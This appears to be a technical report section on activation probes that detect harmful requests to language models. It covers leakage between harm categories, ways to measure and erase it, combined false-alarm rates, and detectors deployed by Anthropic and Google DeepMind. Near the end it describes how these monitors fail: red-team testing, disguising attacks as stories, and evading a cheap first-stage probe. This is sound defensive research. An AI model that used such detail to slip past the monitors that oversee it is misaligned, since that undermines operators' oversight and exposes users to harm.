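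Test contamination can affect a detector's measured quality even if no head fires on the wrong harm. Suppose a request to forge an export licence for rifle parts is in both the fraud test set and the weapons training set. If the probes are separate, the fraud head never trains on this text, so its test score is still a fair measure. But if the heads share a trained layer, training on the weapons label can change how the fraud head scores the request.

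The gradient of the joint loss shows how. Let the weapons head give the text a probability of p, and let its true weapons label be 1. With a linear shared layer z = Uᵀx and a training step of size η, the change in U raises the fraud score of the same text by

η (1 − p) |x|² (a_F · a_W),

where a_F and a_W are the weights of the fraud and weapons heads. If both heads rely on g, a_F · a_W will usually be positive, and the fraud score goes up although no fraud label was involved. For a different text x′, the factor |x|² becomes x·x′. The effect is therefore generally strongest for the same text and close rewordings of it, while unrelated texts change less.

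Using the same text in training and testing can bias the fraud detector's test result in either direction. If the text involves both weapons and fraud, the overlap would tend to make the detector look better than it would on new requests. If the text involves weapons but not fraud, the overlap wrongly raises its fraud score and makes the detector look worse.

The size of the effect should depend on how much the shared layer can memorise. A six-layer network with millions of weights can memorise much more about individual texts than a layer that reduces each activation to four numbers. Test texts can also influence separate probes if the operator uses all the data to choose the layer, scale the activations or fit a fixed projection. These steps normally involve far fewer label-trained numbers than U, so they should matter less.

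No published experiment appears to measure this in harm probes, but evidence from other tasks suggests that shared layers respond differently to examples they were trained on. In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could tell if a shared layer had been trained on a particular task from its output vectors alone. Their data included faces and Stack Overflow posts. The attack worked with fresh examples of the task, but considerably better with the layer's training examples. If an attacker can distinguish training examples from fresh ones by their vectors, a head that uses those vectors may also behave differently on the two kinds of example.

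### Attributes nobody meant to predict

An operator may want to store the features its detectors read, so that it can add a new head later without rerunning the language model. Those features can reveal things that none of the heads predict. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) calls this overlearning, where a model trained for a simple purpose also learns to recognise sensitive attributes that its labels don't cover.

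Their attack has three steps. The attacker collects examples with known values of the attribute, runs them through the model to get their features, and trains a second classifier to predict the attribute from those features. The classifier can then read the attribute from features whose original input the attacker has never seen. Song and Shmatikov tried this on the last hidden layer of several models, where one might expect training to have discarded most irrelevant details:

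| The model's task | Attribute inferred | Choosing the most common answer | Inference from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender from a face | race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| indoor or outdoor scene | type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| age of a tweet's author | which of 151 users wrote it | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| score of a Yelp review | which of 137 users wrote it | 15.9% | 33.1% |

The attributes were only weakly correlated with the task labels in these datasets, so the models didn't need them to predict the task labels. The last two rows are closest to harm detection because they show that features from a text classifier can help identify who wrote the text.

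Song and Shmatikov also trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race. Its features still revealed the race of new faces with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as before. The classifier had learned general facial features that were enough to distinguish groups absent from its training data. An operator can't rule out such leakage by checking which attributes vary in the training data.

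Features computed from a text can't contain more information than the text itself, so overlearning adds little risk while the operator keeps the text. It matters when an operator deletes the text but keeps the features, believing they are anonymous. Similarly, a shared layer computes its output from fixed activations, so the output can't contain more information about the author than the activations do. Storing 4,096-number activations for separate probes is therefore at least as revealing as storing the four numbers from a narrow shared layer.

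Later work on attribute inference is mostly consistent with this. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) assumes that the attacker has access to the model's internal features, so the main risk comes from people who can access stored vectors, not from users who only see a refusal. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks on explanations of model decisions, points out that doing better than always guessing the most common answer isn't enough to show how much a model reveals. The attack should also beat a prediction from obvious proxies. For tweets, a user's favourite topics might identify them without any subtle cue in the features.

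*SoK* also describes experiments by Duddu and Boutet in which explanations revealed attributes such as race or sex better than the model's predictions did, across four datasets and four families of models. In some tests the attribute wasn't part of the input. An operator that logs which words made a probe fire, for example by saving its attention weights, may be storing information that reveals such attributes.

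The attack by Abascal and colleagues reveals which tasks the shared layer was trained on. If harm detectors share such a layer, someone who could query it might learn that the operator monitors for a particular type of weapon. Fixed activations can't reveal this, because the operator's harm labels never influenced them.

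## How can leakage between detectors be measured and reduced?

An operator with several harm heads can start by running every head on examples of every harm and recording how often each head fires on each harm. The table below shows the results for three heads in the simple picture. The common component g has squared length 3, and each category component has squared length 1. The fraud and privacy components have a cosine of 0.5, and the weapons component is orthogonal to both. Each head points from benign text towards its own harm, prompts scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate on benign text.

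| Head | Fraud texts | Privacy texts | Weapons texts | Benign texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fraud | 95% | 88% | 75% | 1% |
| privacy | 88% | 95% | 75% | 1% |
| weapons | 75% | 75% | 95% | 1% |

These are calculated values. No published study appears to give such a table for harm probes.

High entries across a row suggest that the head relies on g. If one entry stands out, like the fraud head's 88% on privacy texts, the category components may overlap, or annotators may have missed some fraud. That entry should include only texts that violate privacy and involve no fraud, because otherwise it counts correct flags as false alarms. Small samples also make the entries imprecise. If a head flags 5 of 100 texts, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

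The table can also miss leakage, because a score can carry more information about other harms than its flag does.

### What a score adds to the true label

To measure leakage, the operator can predict the weapons label from the true fraud label alone, and then from the fraud label together with the fraud head's score. Any improvement in the prediction from adding the score is leakage.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, developed a test of this kind for image embeddings, the vectors that a vision model computes from pictures. Applied to harms, let β be the share of weapons texts that involve fraud minus the share of other texts that do. The true fraud label then predicts weapons with an AUROC of

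½ + |β|/2.

If half of weapons texts and a tenth of other texts involve fraud, β is 0.4 and the fraud label alone predicts weapons with an AUROC of 0.70. A fraud score that reaches 0.85 must therefore leak.

A fraud score that reaches only 0.65 may leak too. Suppose fraud and weapons are independent, each present in half the texts, and the score is 1 when exactly one of them is present. The score alone gives no information about weapons, but together with the fraud label it determines the weapons label exactly. He and colleagues therefore use a conditional AUROC, which compares weapons texts with other texts that have the same fraud label, then averages the results for the two fraud labels, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

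In their main example, they tried to erase signs of a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays while keeping signs of a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier using the erased embeddings still predicted the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. Testing on all patients together can hide this leakage, because the classifier's AUROC there was 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone.

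For harm heads, measured leakage also depends on the comparison texts. In the earlier example with harms A, B and C, the score along g + s_A separates B from benign text with an AUROC of 0.98, but separates B from C with an AUROC of 0.5. The score therefore leaks that B is harmful, but not which harm it is. Running the test once with benign texts and once without them would distinguish leakage about general harmfulness from leakage about the specific harm.

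Leakage can exist even when the conditional AUROC is 0.5. The classifier may be too weak to find it, or the score may predict well within one group but not on average. Chance can also push the value above 0.5, and shuffling the weapons labels among texts with the same fraud label shows by how much. For the X-rays, He and colleagues required a value above 0.578, partly because each test fold had only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung. Rare combinations of harms would cause the same problem.

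### Control labels and grouped splits

A head may also do well because it has memorised its training material. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task with meaningless labels. The real task was to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word got a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so "love" might always count as a preposition. A probe can only learn such tags by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

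| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer hardly improved performance on the real task but made memorisation much easier. This is a reason to prefer a narrow shared layer for harm heads, even if it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

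Harm datasets need a different control, because whole prompts and their sources are easier to memorise than single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a language model's reasoning will succeed. For its controls, it shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that each position keeps its success rate. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B. An operator could likewise shuffle fraud labels within each dataset. A head trained on the shuffled labels can learn to recognise datasets with a lot of fraud, but it can't learn to recognise fraud itself.

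Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when probes read a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy doesn't measure the probe's capacity alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that assigning each word a random label creates a trivial task unlike real language. Selectivity is therefore best used to compare heads on the same activations. It doesn't detect cross-category false alarms, since a highly selective fraud head may still fire on every weapons request.

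All these tests also need a split that keeps related texts together. He and colleagues put all images of one person or patient on the same side of the split, and used different people to fit the erasure and to train the classifier that tested it. For harms, the split would keep together each family of texts, meaning a source prompt and its paraphrases, translations, jailbreak versions and matched counterparts. If two datasets contain versions of the same prompt, those versions belong to one family. Each family then goes entirely to training or testing, for every head and for any step that shares data between heads.

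The operator can check the split with control labels, by giving each family a random label and training a head to predict it. A head can't learn the random labels of families outside its training data, so its test accuracy should be at chance. If it isn't, related texts have probably ended up on both sides of the split.

Grouping by family doesn't remove stylistic patterns shared across a whole dataset, which hurt Fomin's probes. Holding out entire datasets is a stricter test, but it needs at least two sources for every harm.

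### Leakage scores from concept models

Researchers who study concept bottleneck models have several numerical leakage scores that an operator could adapt. Parisini and colleagues compare the information that a learned score S_A and a true label Y_A carry about a final answer Y:

max(0, [I(S_A; Y) − I(Y_A; Y)] / H(Y)).

If Y is the weapons label, the formula measures leakage from weapons into the fraud score as a share of the total uncertainty about weapons. For the score along g + s_A in the earlier example, the result is (0.21 − 0.016) / 0.469 = 0.41. If Y is the system's decision to block a request, the formula measures how well the fraud score predicts that decision.

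Their other measure compares two scores with each other, again relative to the true labels. It's less suitable for harm heads. In the example, the directions for A and B have a cosine of 0.75, so random variation in benign text moves both scores together. This variation alone gives the scores 0.60 bits of mutual information, even though the texts contain neither harm. Comparing a score with the other harm's true label avoids the problem.

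To compute an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, researchers train small networks to predict each concept's true label from every other concept's score, then compare their AUROCs with those of networks given true labels instead of scores. Parisini and colleagues found that the measure was well above zero even for models that can't leak by construction, because their concepts are yes-or-no and their halves are trained separately. It also varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model.

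Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, condition on the true concepts, as the test of He and colleagues does. They use a decision tree to estimate I(Y; S | c), the information that scores S add about Y once the true concepts c are known. The tree splits the data first by the true concepts and then by the scores. For harms, the operator would take all texts without A and split them by head A's score. In the example, a split at the head's threshold of 2 removes 0.30 of the 0.50 bits of uncertainty about B among these texts. Unlike a single average, the tree also shows which texts the leakage affects.

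A set of heads may reveal more together than any pair does. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) rank concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. They then predict the answer from the first concept, the first two, and so on. At each step, one classifier uses the learned scores and another uses the true values, and the leakage measure averages the gaps between their F1 scores. On a dataset of coloured shapes, one model's concept scores had an AUROC of 0.99, yet its leakage was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator could use the same method to predict the weapons label from the harms least related to weapons. However, the classifiers are linear, so the measure can miss information that only a nonlinear classifier would find.

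### Changing the training examples

If a head fires on other harms because it has never seen them, the simplest remedy is to add them to its negative set. In the example, let a = g + s_A and b = g + s_B be the average activations of the two harms, measured from the benign average. Head A originally points along a. With B among the negatives, the direction that leaves the widest margin between a and the negatives' averages is

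a − ¾b = ¼g + s_A − ¾s_B.

This direction gives B and benign text an average score of 0 and A an average of 1.75. With a threshold halfway between these averages, the head catches 91% of A and flags 9% of B and 9% of benign text. The larger negative set removes most of the false alarms that the head along a raises on B, but it adds false alarms on benign text because the new head uses only a quarter of g.

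Using other harms as negatives also reduces leakage only from the harms included. The new head still flags 43% of harm C examples, which were not in the negative set. If nearly all the negatives are other harms, training favours the score s_A − s_B, which places benign text halfway between A and B.

As in joint training, a missing label can't be treated as a negative one. A weapons dataset without fraud labels can't count as "not fraud", because some of its requests may involve both harms.

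Matched pairs can keep the head from learning differences in topic or style. The pairs that Park and colleagues wrote compare a harmful request with a harmless one, so they isolate the whole shift g + s_k. Separating fraud from weapons needs pairs that replace one harm with the other and keep the rest of the request the same. To stop the fraud head from responding to weapons, training can also use pairs x and x′ that differ only in whether a weapon is involved and add the penalty

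γ Σ (S_A(x) − S_A(x′))²,

where γ sets its strength. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, suggest a similar approach, in which training makes a model's representations of both versions agree. They point out that it works only as well as the pairs cover the concept. Pairs about rifles wouldn't teach a head to ignore nerve agents.

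### Projecting out a direction

An operator can also remove another harm's direction b from each activation vector x before passing it to the head, using the same projection as the 55-probe study. If b has length 1, the projection subtracts (x·b) b from x.

Suppose fraud and weapons have shifts of length 1 at an angle of 60°, say a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866). Since a·b = 0.5, removing b turns a into

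(1, 0) − 0.5 × (0.5, 0.866) = (0.75, −0.433).

Its squared length is 0.5625 + 0.1875 = 0.75. The fraud head can no longer respond to the weapons direction, but it has also lost a quarter of the squared length of its own signal. Closer directions cost more. With the same scatter as before, a refitted fraud head would do as follows against benign text:

| Angle between the harms | Squared length left | AUROC for fraud |
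|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 0.92 |
| 60° | 75% | 0.89 |
| 30° | 25% | 0.76 |
| 18° | 9% | 0.67 |

The earlier example with 55 nearly parallel harm vectors gave an angle of 18°. Projection would ruin detection in that case, because the directions consist mostly of g.

In the example with A and B, projecting b out of a leaves a − ¾b, the same direction that came from adding B to the negative set. The two methods agree here because scatter is equal in every direction. In general, training with a larger negative set balances false alarms against missed cases, while projection removes b even if that leads to more missed cases.

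The projection reduces detection most when a request contains both harms. Suppose requests for forged export licences for rifle parts have an average activation of g + s_A + s_B. The original head A gives them an average score of 4 and catches 98% of them. After the projection, the average score is 1 and the head catches 57%, because the weapons content now lowers the fraud score.

Co-occurrence can also tilt the direction that the operator removes. Suppose the fraud direction a and the weapons direction b are orthogonal and equally long, and the operator estimates b by subtracting the average representation of the other texts from that of the weapons texts. If the share of texts involving fraud is higher by β among the weapons texts, the estimate is b + βa. Removing this estimate leaves 1/(1 + β²) of a's squared length, or 86% at β = 0.4, whereas removing b itself would leave all of it.

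Taking the direction from a trained probe is no safer. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the right feature separates the classes perfectly. Suppose one feature separates weapons texts from all others, and a fraud feature happens to sort the texts nearest the boundary correctly. Training that maximises the margin will give the fraud feature some weight, because this moves those texts further from the boundary. Removing the probe's direction then damages the fraud signal too.

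Their experiments started with classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept at all, so a correct removal method should have left them unchanged. The researchers repeatedly trained a probe for the concept and projected out its direction. When the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation between the task and the concept except zero. Stopping when accuracy began to drop could leave the classifier more reliant on the unwanted concept than it was at the start, as happened on artificial sentences where the task and concept labels agreed 80% of the time.

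Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that removal doesn't change a classifier known to be clean. They also propose a spuriousness score,

|1 − Acc / Acc*|,

where Acc is the classifier's accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation and Acc* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. If fraud and weapons tend to occur together, those examples are the texts with exactly one of the two. An accuracy of 72% against a clean head's 90% gives a score of 0.20. To get the clean head, the operator can train on texts that all have the same weapons label.

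Removing one direction may also leave the information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that a new probe trained after the removal matched the old one's original accuracy in every case tested. For example, a signal stored in two coordinates, as (y, y), survives the loss of either. The experiments covered tasks such as tracking bracket depth in small models, but the 55-probe study of harms found much the same. The operator should therefore test a projection by training a new weapons predictor on the projected activations, because the old probe will fail even if the information remains.

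### Least-squares erasure

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that removes all linear information about a label and comes with a guarantee. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. The method rests on an equivalence: no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction of the label, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

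Here W rescales the centred activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the direction that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the activations gives each class the same average. Of all linear edits that do this, this one changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no label, it removes a single direction.

The guarantee covers linear classifiers on the data used to fit the erasure. He and colleagues tested how well probes could still detect an erased attribute in photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. On the fitting data, linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new faces, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

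The limit to linear classifiers matters less if the harm heads are linear, but equal averages can be the wrong goal when harms co-occur. Suppose fraud adds 4 to the fraud head's score, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and β is again 0.4. The fraud head's average score should then be 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 higher on weapons texts, because more of them involve fraud. Erasing the weapons label makes the averages equal, which, if nothing else changes, lowers every weapons text's score by 1.6 relative to other texts. At a threshold of 2, the head then catches 66% of fraud that involves weapons and 98% of other fraud.

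This conflict doesn't depend on the particular erasure method. Let q be the share of texts with fraud. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations with and without fraud, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of those texts that involve weapons. The covariance between the activations and the weapons label is

(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where c₀ and c₁ are the covariances within non-fraud and fraud texts. LEACE makes the whole sum zero. If the harms are associated and fraud is still linearly detectable, the last term isn't zero, so c₀ or c₁ can't be zero either. Weapons information then remains among texts with the same fraud label.

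He and colleagues therefore make c₀ and c₁ zero and leave the last term alone. Their version, TC-LEACE, removes up to two directions. It needs both labels to fit the erasure but no labels to apply it. On the X-rays, the AUROCs were:

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| chest tube given the diagnosis, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
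| chest tube given the diagnosis, best of linear and nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost with LEACE, with similar leakage. On faces, it outperformed LEACE only for strongly associated attributes, so ordinary LEACE should do about as well for harms that rarely co-occur. He and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts each attribute's overall average effect from the embeddings. This *raised* a neural network's AUROC for predicting the tube given the diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142.

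These experiments used images, and the estimate for the rare combination of a tube without a collapsed lung used about 100 examples. Harm data would also have few examples of some combinations, and language-model activations have several times as many dimensions.

### Adversarial training of shared features

When heads share a trained layer, training can discourage that layer from encoding particular information. Liu, Qiu and Huang (2017), in *Adversarial Multi-task Learning for Text Classification*, gave each task private features alongside the shared ones and used an adversary to keep the two apart. In a typical version, a discriminator tries to identify the task from the shared features. It learns by reducing its own loss L_D, while the shared layer and heads reduce

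Σ_k λ_k L_k − γL_D.

Training therefore rewards the shared layer when the discriminator fails. Liu and colleagues reported benefits on 16 text classification tasks and found that the shared features transferred to new tasks.

For harm heads, this could keep s_k out of the shared features and leave g there. It wouldn't stop a fraud head from firing on weapons texts, because g causes those false alarms. The private features would have to correct for g, and a rare harm has few labels for training them. *Discovering Differential Features* (2019) also finds that private features from such designs still aren't independent enough of one another.

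Kumar and colleagues obtained worse results when they used adversarial training to remove a concept correlated with the main task. The training reduced reliance on the concept in the sentence-contradiction task but didn't eliminate it. On two sets of tweets, it made no significant difference, and it caused one classifier that hadn't used the concept to start using it. The discriminator's accuracy is a poor measure of success because correlated concepts predict each other. If fraud and weapons co-occur, even a feature that encodes only fraud predicts weapons better than chance, and pushing the discriminator to chance would damage fraud detection.

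### A general detector followed by category heads

The remedies so far use one score to separate fraud from both benign text, which requires g, and other harms, which requires s_k. A two-stage design uses a separate score for each task. A general detector first flags harmful texts, and category heads trained only on harmful texts then identify which harm each contains.

With A and B equally common, the best general direction is a + b, and the best direction for telling them apart is s_A − s_B. The table compares this design with the single heads from the example, with every threshold halfway between the relevant averages. It gives the share of texts flagged as A:

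| Design | A | B | A and B together | C | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| head trained against benign text | 98% | 84% | 98% | 84% | 2% |
| head with B in the negative set | 91% | 9% | 57% | 43% | 9% |
| head along s_A | 84% | 16% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| two stages | 89% | 8% | 50% | 45% | 2% |

The two-stage design is the only one with few false alarms on both B and benign text. It does poorly on texts with both harms, because s_A − s_B treats the categories as alternatives. A category head along s_A alone would catch about 84% of these texts but would also flag about 16% of B. The general detector also catches 91% of harm C, but the category head assigns half of those texts to A. The design therefore needs a "harmful, type unknown" result for texts where no category score is high enough.

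No published work appears to have tested this design on harm probes. A fair test would compare it with single heads that have other harms in their negative sets, using the same labels and the same false-positive rate on benign text. The design would need to produce fewer cross-category false alarms on families and datasets that neither design had seen, without detecting less of each head's own harm. The cross-category table would need a separate column for texts with two harms, because an average could hide the drop from 98% to 50%. Leaving one harm out of training entirely would show whether the general detector catches it and whether the category heads wrongly flag it.

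The test should also include a harm with little of the common component. Copyright is a likely candidate, because Islam and Surdeanu's classifier detected it poorly after training on other harms. If the general detector scores requests to infringe copyright as benign, they never reach the copyright head, however accurate it is.

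## What happens when several detectors run on one deployed model?

Several heads running together can block many more harmless requests than any one of them would alone. Suppose an operator runs 14 harm heads, sets each to flag 1% of harmless requests, and blocks a request whenever any head flags it. If the heads make errors independently, a harmless request has a 0.99¹⁴, or 86.9%, chance of passing all of them, so the operator blocks 13.1% of harmless requests. If the heads always err on the same requests, the operator blocks only 1%.

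Real heads fall between these cases. In the simple picture, where scatter is equal in every direction, the correlation between two heads' scores on harmless text equals the cosine between their directions. That cosine is 0.75 in the earlier example with harms A and B, and 0.95 in the one with 55 nearly parallel harm vectors. The middle column of the table gives the combined false-positive rate for 14 such heads. The last column covers texts that contain two harms and assumes each of the two relevant heads catches 80% of them on its own.

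| Cosine between heads | Harmless texts flagged by any of 14 heads | Two-harm texts caught by either relevant head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 5.3% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 2.3% | 83% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 80% |

Shared features make heads err on the same texts, which lowers the combined false-positive rate. A harmless question about poison in a detective novel may lie far along g, which raises every head's score. A fraud request in bland business language may lie only a little way along g, so every head gives it a low score. Heads that rely on the same features are therefore less useful as backups for one another. A narrow shared layer makes their errors overlap even more.

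An operator who wants a combined false-positive rate of at most 1% can set each of the 14 heads to 1%/14, or about 0.07%. This works however correlated the heads are, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates. But it makes every head miss more harmful texts, and such a low rate is hard to measure because 10,000 harmless texts would produce only about seven flags per head. If the heads are strongly correlated, the limit is also stricter than it needs to be. Measuring the combined rate directly on harmless traffic and adjusting all the thresholds together would miss fewer harmful texts. Running category heads only on texts that a general detector has flagged also keeps the combined rate at or below the general detector's rate.

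### A threshold for each head

The same raw score may be ordinary for one head and extreme for another, so each head needs its own calibration. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* introduces CAM-Steer, which calibrates heads separately for seven categories: hate, drugs, financial crime, privacy, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The method reads the activation of the last prompt token at one layer.

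For each category, the researchers averaged the activations of 200 harmful prompts and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a harmful prototype u_k. They made a safe prototype v in the same way from 200 safe prompts, which all seven categories share. A new activation, also scaled to length 1 and written z, gets the margin

m_k = z·u_k − z·v.

This equals z·(u_k − v), so each category has a linear probe on the scaled activation. CAM-Steer then converts the margin to a risk score,

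risk_k = (m_k − a_k) / (b_k − a_k),

and cuts it off at 0 and 1. Here a_k is the 95th percentile of the margins for held-out safe prompts, and b_k is the median margin for held-out prompts with harm k. Suppose a_k is 0.02 and b_k is 0.06 for fraud, while the values for violence are 0.04 and 0.05. A margin of 0.05 then gives a risk of 0.75 for fraud and 1 for violence.

This calibration should give a positive score to 5% of safe prompts and the maximum score to half of the harmful ones. The researchers measured 5.62% and 50.22%. They used 200 safe prompts to set a_k, so ten prompts lay above the threshold. A 1% target would have left only two, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

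As with independent sigmoids, a request to steal someone's identity can score high on both privacy and financial crime. Training also allows such overlaps, since a prompt with several labels can contribute to the prototype of each. But a_k depends only on safe prompts, so the calibration doesn't prevent a drug request from scoring high on violence through g. Averaged over three models, the AUROC for separating prompts with a category's label from prompts without it ranged from 0.739 to 0.857 across the seven categories. The best single result was 0.968 on Qwen3-8B, and the worst was 0.650 on Gemma-2-9B-IT.

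CAM-Steer's main results are higher, but they measure steering rather than detection. The method uses the risk scores to change the model's activations, and GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the response is safe. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering raised the share of safe responses from 72.4% to 92.7%, and from 76.1% to 87.7% on prompts with two to five harms. The model can respond safely even when the category scores are wrong. For example, using only the direction of the highest-scoring category lowered the success rate on the seven categories by at most 2.1 percentage points.

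CAM-Steer also steers whenever any of its seven scores is above zero, which makes it a rare measurement of a combined alarm. With a 5% false-positive rate per head and independent errors, it would steer on 30% of harmless prompts. On six benchmarks of harmless tasks, such as maths, coding and general instructions, it steered on none of the prompts with Qwen3-8B, 3.8% with Llama and 16.2% with Gemma. The same calibration rule can therefore produce very different combined rates on different models. These rates don't show how correlated the heads are, because maths problems differ from the safe prompts used to set the thresholds.

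### The laboratories' detectors

Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have described detectors that reuse the activations of the model they guard. Each detector in the table has one output, except CAM-Steer, which is included for comparison.

| System | Harms covered | What it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* | biological weapons | computation with the guarded model |
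| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, under one label | computation with the guarded model |
| Kramár and colleagues, main experiments | cyber-attacks | computation with the guarded model |
| CAM-Steer | seven categories | activation and safe prototype across categories |

None of these systems has a trained layer shared by detectors for different harms. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected has ten attention heads, but they all contribute to a single score for cyber misuse. The laboratories' results therefore provide evidence about running a probe on a large deployed model, but little about joint training.

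Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They compared linear probes with a classifier built by retraining only the last layer of a Claude 3 Sonnet model. The retrained layer performed about as well as a separate classifier that used a quarter as much compute as the guarded model. The better linear probes outperformed a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but did worse than one that used 9%.

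They also used these detectors to decide which prompts to pass to a more expensive classifier. The cost of such a system on harmless traffic is

cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If a probe costs 0.1% as much as the guarded model, the second classifier costs as much as the whole model, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. The costs in the study are illustrative, because Anthropic doesn't disclose the architecture.

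Some of these two-stage systems slightly outperformed the more compute-intensive second classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two stages made different errors, so the probe screened out harmless prompts that the second classifier would have flagged. But an attacker who evades the probe also avoids the second classifier, and the researchers hadn't tested the probes against people attacking them directly.

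*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later Anthropic system that did undergo such testing. A linear probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

using the scores before the sigmoid. In a month of shadow deployment on real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. That rate includes correct flags as well as false ones. Even 14 systems with this flag rate would together flag at most 0.7% of traffic.

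Testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that worked on all eight target questions. This result applies to the probe and classifier together. An earlier version of the probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

The researchers also measured how similarly the detectors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. Two external classifiers ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and an external classifier did. A weighted average of the probe's and the small classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than a combination of two external classifiers, although the researchers chose the weights on the test set. For an operator with many harm heads on the same activations, a separate text classifier may therefore be a better backup than another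 head.

### Long inputs

Google DeepMind's probes run on the prompts users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues trained them mostly on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. For these tests, they put a request for help with a cyber-attack before, after or within a large amount of ordinary code.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
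|---|---|---|
| linear, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| attention within short windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Mean pooling fails because a 100-token request makes up only one part in 9,000 of a prompt this long. Cunningham and colleagues had found the same weakness and replaced the mean with an exponential moving average,

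e_t = 0.5 × score_t + 0.5 × e_(t−1),

using the highest value of e_t in the prompt as the probe's output. This picks up a short harmful passage, but it is also sensitive to a few unusual tokens in harmless text. In the Gemini tests it flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, as well as 13.6% of the long harmless prompts.

Taking the maximum score over tokens raises the same problem as combining heads, because every token is another chance for a false alarm. If each of 900,000 tokens independently had a one-in-a-million chance of an extreme score, 59% of harmless prompts that long would contain at least one. This calculation exaggerates the effect because neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but false alarms should still become more common as prompts get longer. Running 14 heads that each take a maximum would add more false alarms.

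The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected reduces the problem by taking an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and using the highest average as the score. This worked nearly as well as training an attention probe on long prompts, which raised training costs 22-fold.

They chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of the error rates on several validation sets. False positives on ordinary traffic were weighted 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2. An extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. An operator with several detector heads could choose different weights for each harm, since missing a request for a nerve agent is worse than missing an insult.

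Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified cases it scored very high or very low, and Flash classified the rest. The best combinations had lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped considerably. Neither detector reliably caught deliberately disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%.

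### Probes and text classifiers on the same responses

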